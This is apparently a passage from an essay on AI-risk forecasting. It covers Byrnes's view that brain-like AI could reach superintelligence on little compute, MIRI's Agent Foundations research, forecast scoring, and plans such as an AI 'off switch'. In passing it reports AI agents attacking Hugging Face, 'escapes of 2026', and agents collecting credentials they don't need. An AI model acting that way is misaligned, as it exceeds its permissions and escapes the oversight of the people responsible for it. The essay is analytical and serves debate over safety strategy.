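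Byrnes's 95 percent figure is an impression. He names organizations whose staff he thinks nearly all fit the description, and says he scrolled past 20 posts on a research forum before finding one that didn't assume language models. Counting posts is also an unreliable way to measure belief, since a researcher who expects a new kind of AI may still work on language models because they are the most capable systems available. Byrnes is probably right that most of the work would have to change if the paradigm did.

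His alternative looks a lot like the early model. He believes intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit in a small genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. With that same design, unmodified, humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets. He thinks someone will eventually find a comparable learning algorithm, probably within 5 to 25 years, though he stresses that nobody knows.

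Byrnes guesses that training a human-level AI of this kind would take about a thousandth of the computing power GPT-4 needed, or roughly 2 × 10²² operations, and that one gaming graphics card might be enough. Getting from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence might take at most 30 person-years of research and two years, even if AI did none of the research. *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. Tens of thousands of groups could then build a superintelligence, and monitoring large data centres would do little good.

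If Byrnes is right, people have been too quick to count the early claims about small teams and little hardware as failures. Those claims would be wrong about how AI reached its present level but right about the AI that matters most. The calculation above would then have to be redone, treating today's model as the one with mistaken mechanisms.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* gave the best reply, arguing that developers would first run a weak, inefficient version of the new algorithm on their biggest computers, probably in combination with language models. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. An algorithm with a simple core can also take a long time to develop. The commenter thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models,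 yet those models took many years to develop. Even in Go, where AlphaZero learned without human games, the commenter estimated that going from skilled human to far beyond the best human took 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

This argument is convincing about the first such systems. Byrnes answers that a slow takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it well short of superintelligence, and he can't think of one. Computing power is an obvious candidate as long as early versions are inefficient.

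There is now some evidence about language models themselves. In the 2026 interview, Byrnes withdrew his old prediction that they would "plateau", because they might keep improving in some ways and not others. He said he would have been surprised by how much they can do. But he still thought they struggled more the further a task was from anything people had already done.

His 2025 essay used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, to illustrate that a problem can resist everyone for a long time and still have an elegant solution, as he suspects intelligence does. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of code that the proof checker Lean can verify. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone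 asked him at dinner the night before whether this was still several years away, and he replied that people should no longer be sure of such things.

The proof is strong evidence that language models can do what no person has done, at least where a computer can check the answer. It does not refute Byrnes's main claim, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. His standard for real general intelligence is an AI that plans a company, founds it and grows it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

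Ruthenis, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, suggests a more precise test, which is whether language models get steadily better at conceptually new mathematics. Settling conjectures one after another may not take much conceptual novelty. But if the models pass this test, they may also get better at producing new ideas in general, including ideas for AI that isn't based on deep learning. Byrnes could then be right that superintelligence needs another paradigm, and the rest of the field could be right that language models lead to superintelligence, because the models would discover that paradigm. Byrnes considered this possibility in 2025 and disagreed. He expected language models to remain useful research tools, much like other software. That prediction looks considerably weaker after a year in which they took over a growing share of AI research.

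### Research for the wrong kind of system

People can have the right priority and still work on the wrong thing. The clearest example is MIRI, the early thinkers' own institute, though its case is more complicated than critics suggest.

From 2013, MIRI concentrated on what it called Agent Foundations, mathematical research into how an idealized rational agent should reason and choose. One problem was how a program that relies on formal proof could trust an improved version of itself. Suppose the program will only switch on a successor after proving that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, the program has to prove that its own proofs are reliable. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *P* is provable in this system, then *P* is true" can already prove *P*. Only an inconsistent system, which proves everything, can prove this for every *P*, so a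 program with a consistent system can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

The problem of self-trust is interesting, and it is urgent if the first superhuman AI will be a program that rewrites itself step by step and checks each step by proof. Claude doesn't help build its successors that way. Solving the problem would not have told anyone how to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

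In 2017, MIRI turned to an engineering-heavy set of research directions. Nate Soares wrote in December 2020 that this work had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was judging this later work, though people sometimes apply his verdict to the mathematics. MIRI kept its small Agent Foundations team but did not try to expand it. According to MIRI (2024), it began cutting alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned to public awareness and governance in 2023.

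MIRI's leaders thought that nobody, including themselves, had made enough progress on aligning an AI smarter than people, and that too little time was left. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than they expected. An international agreement to halt AI development therefore seemed more promising to them than a technical solution. They also did not give having studied the wrong kind of system as a reason.

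Still, the model of idealized agents shaped what MIRI worked on, and MIRI ran short of time. It is hard to estimate how much this set MIRI back. A researcher who ignored idealized agents in 2013 and studied neural networks would have had image classifiers to work with, and could have learned little from them about agents that deceive people. By 2018 the same choice would have been much more valuable, because the transformer existed and language models were beginning to improve. So part of the mistake was staying too long with a reasonable first guess. The mathematics may still prove useful if future AIs resemble ideal agents more than present ones do.

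One commenter on MIRI's strategy update blamed the lack of progress on the concepts that the researchers shared. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to absolute rest, and Lorentz and Poincaré never took the last step to special relativity even though they had many of its main ideas. The commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed their own approach to alignment, many with similar assumptions, so their lack of progress was poor evidence that the problem was hopeless. They recommended more conceptual research by people who think differently from one another. This seems better than giving up on theory, since another group with one shared model would run the same risk of getting stuck.

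The field could now repeat the mistake on a larger scale. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that language models get most of their ability from imitating people, which is one reason he expects brain-like AI to be more dangerous. If he is right, methods such as reading a language model's written reasoning may be useless for that AI, but if he is wrong, his own years of research into the brain's social instincts may be misdirected. A commenter replied that pretraining probably supplies the models' basic concepts and that reinforcement learning then changes them to an unknown degree. Until researchers can measure that degree, it would be unwise to rely entirely on either view.

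### Better evidence for the next decision

People can find out sooner whether a model deserves trust if its supporters publish dated predictions and someone scores them. The State of AI Report, an investor's annual review, publishes its predictions and scores them itself. It counts 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a score of 57 percent with half credit for the partial ones. This openness is rare and useful, but a hit rate alone is weak evidence of skill because a forecaster can raise it by choosing easier questions.

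Stating probabilities solves part of this problem. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists one easier and one harder task in each of five areas, such as playing video games and doing mathematics. It gives each easier task about an 80 percent chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year, and each harder one about 20 percent. If those probabilities are accurate, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Ten predictions are too few to prove much, though several years of them would be informative. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see all five easier predictions come true about a third of the time.

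Even an accurate forecast date doesn't test a mechanism unless rival mechanisms imply different dates. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that general AI was nine years away. If it arrives in 2032, that will be almost no evidence about whether AI will seek power, because plenty of people who expect safe AI would have given a similar date.

Byrnes's claim that language models will never build a large company by themselves is a better prediction, because people who expect these models to become superintelligent must disagree with it. Its only flaw is that it has no date, so it could be proved wrong but never right. People who expect language models to succeed at this could name a year by which it will happen, so that their prediction could also be proved wrong. Supporters of the early account of AI's goals could likewise predict how often agents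 with unrelated tasks will start collecting credentials they don't need, and how that rate will change as the agents become more capable.

At least one MIRI supporter has accepted this kind of test in principle. In a comment on MIRI's strategy update, the supporter wrote that MIRI should keep saying alignment is very hard, because it believes so. But if real progress turns out to be easier than MIRI expects, the commenter added, people should also trust MIRI's other views less and give more weight to the organizations that got it right.

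Until such results come in, it makes sense to prefer plans that work under more than one model. Suppose one plan would cut the risk by ten percentage points if language models lead to superintelligence and by nothing if they don't, while another would cut it by six points either way. The first plan is better only if the chance that language models lead to superintelligence is above 60 percent. Someone who is 95 percent sure they will should choose it, but the history of the field is a good reason to hesitate before becoming that confident.

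Few plans are as robust as they first appear. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field. This works well if AI needs huge data centres but badly if a gaming card is enough. Byrnes thinks it would help somewhat if governments announced that AI companies can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law. That measure doesn't depend on what the companies are building. He also wants researchers to work out how to test an unfamiliar AI safely inside a sealed environment before anyone has a dangerous one to test. The escapes of 2026 are a good reason to do that even if the next dangerous AI is another language model.
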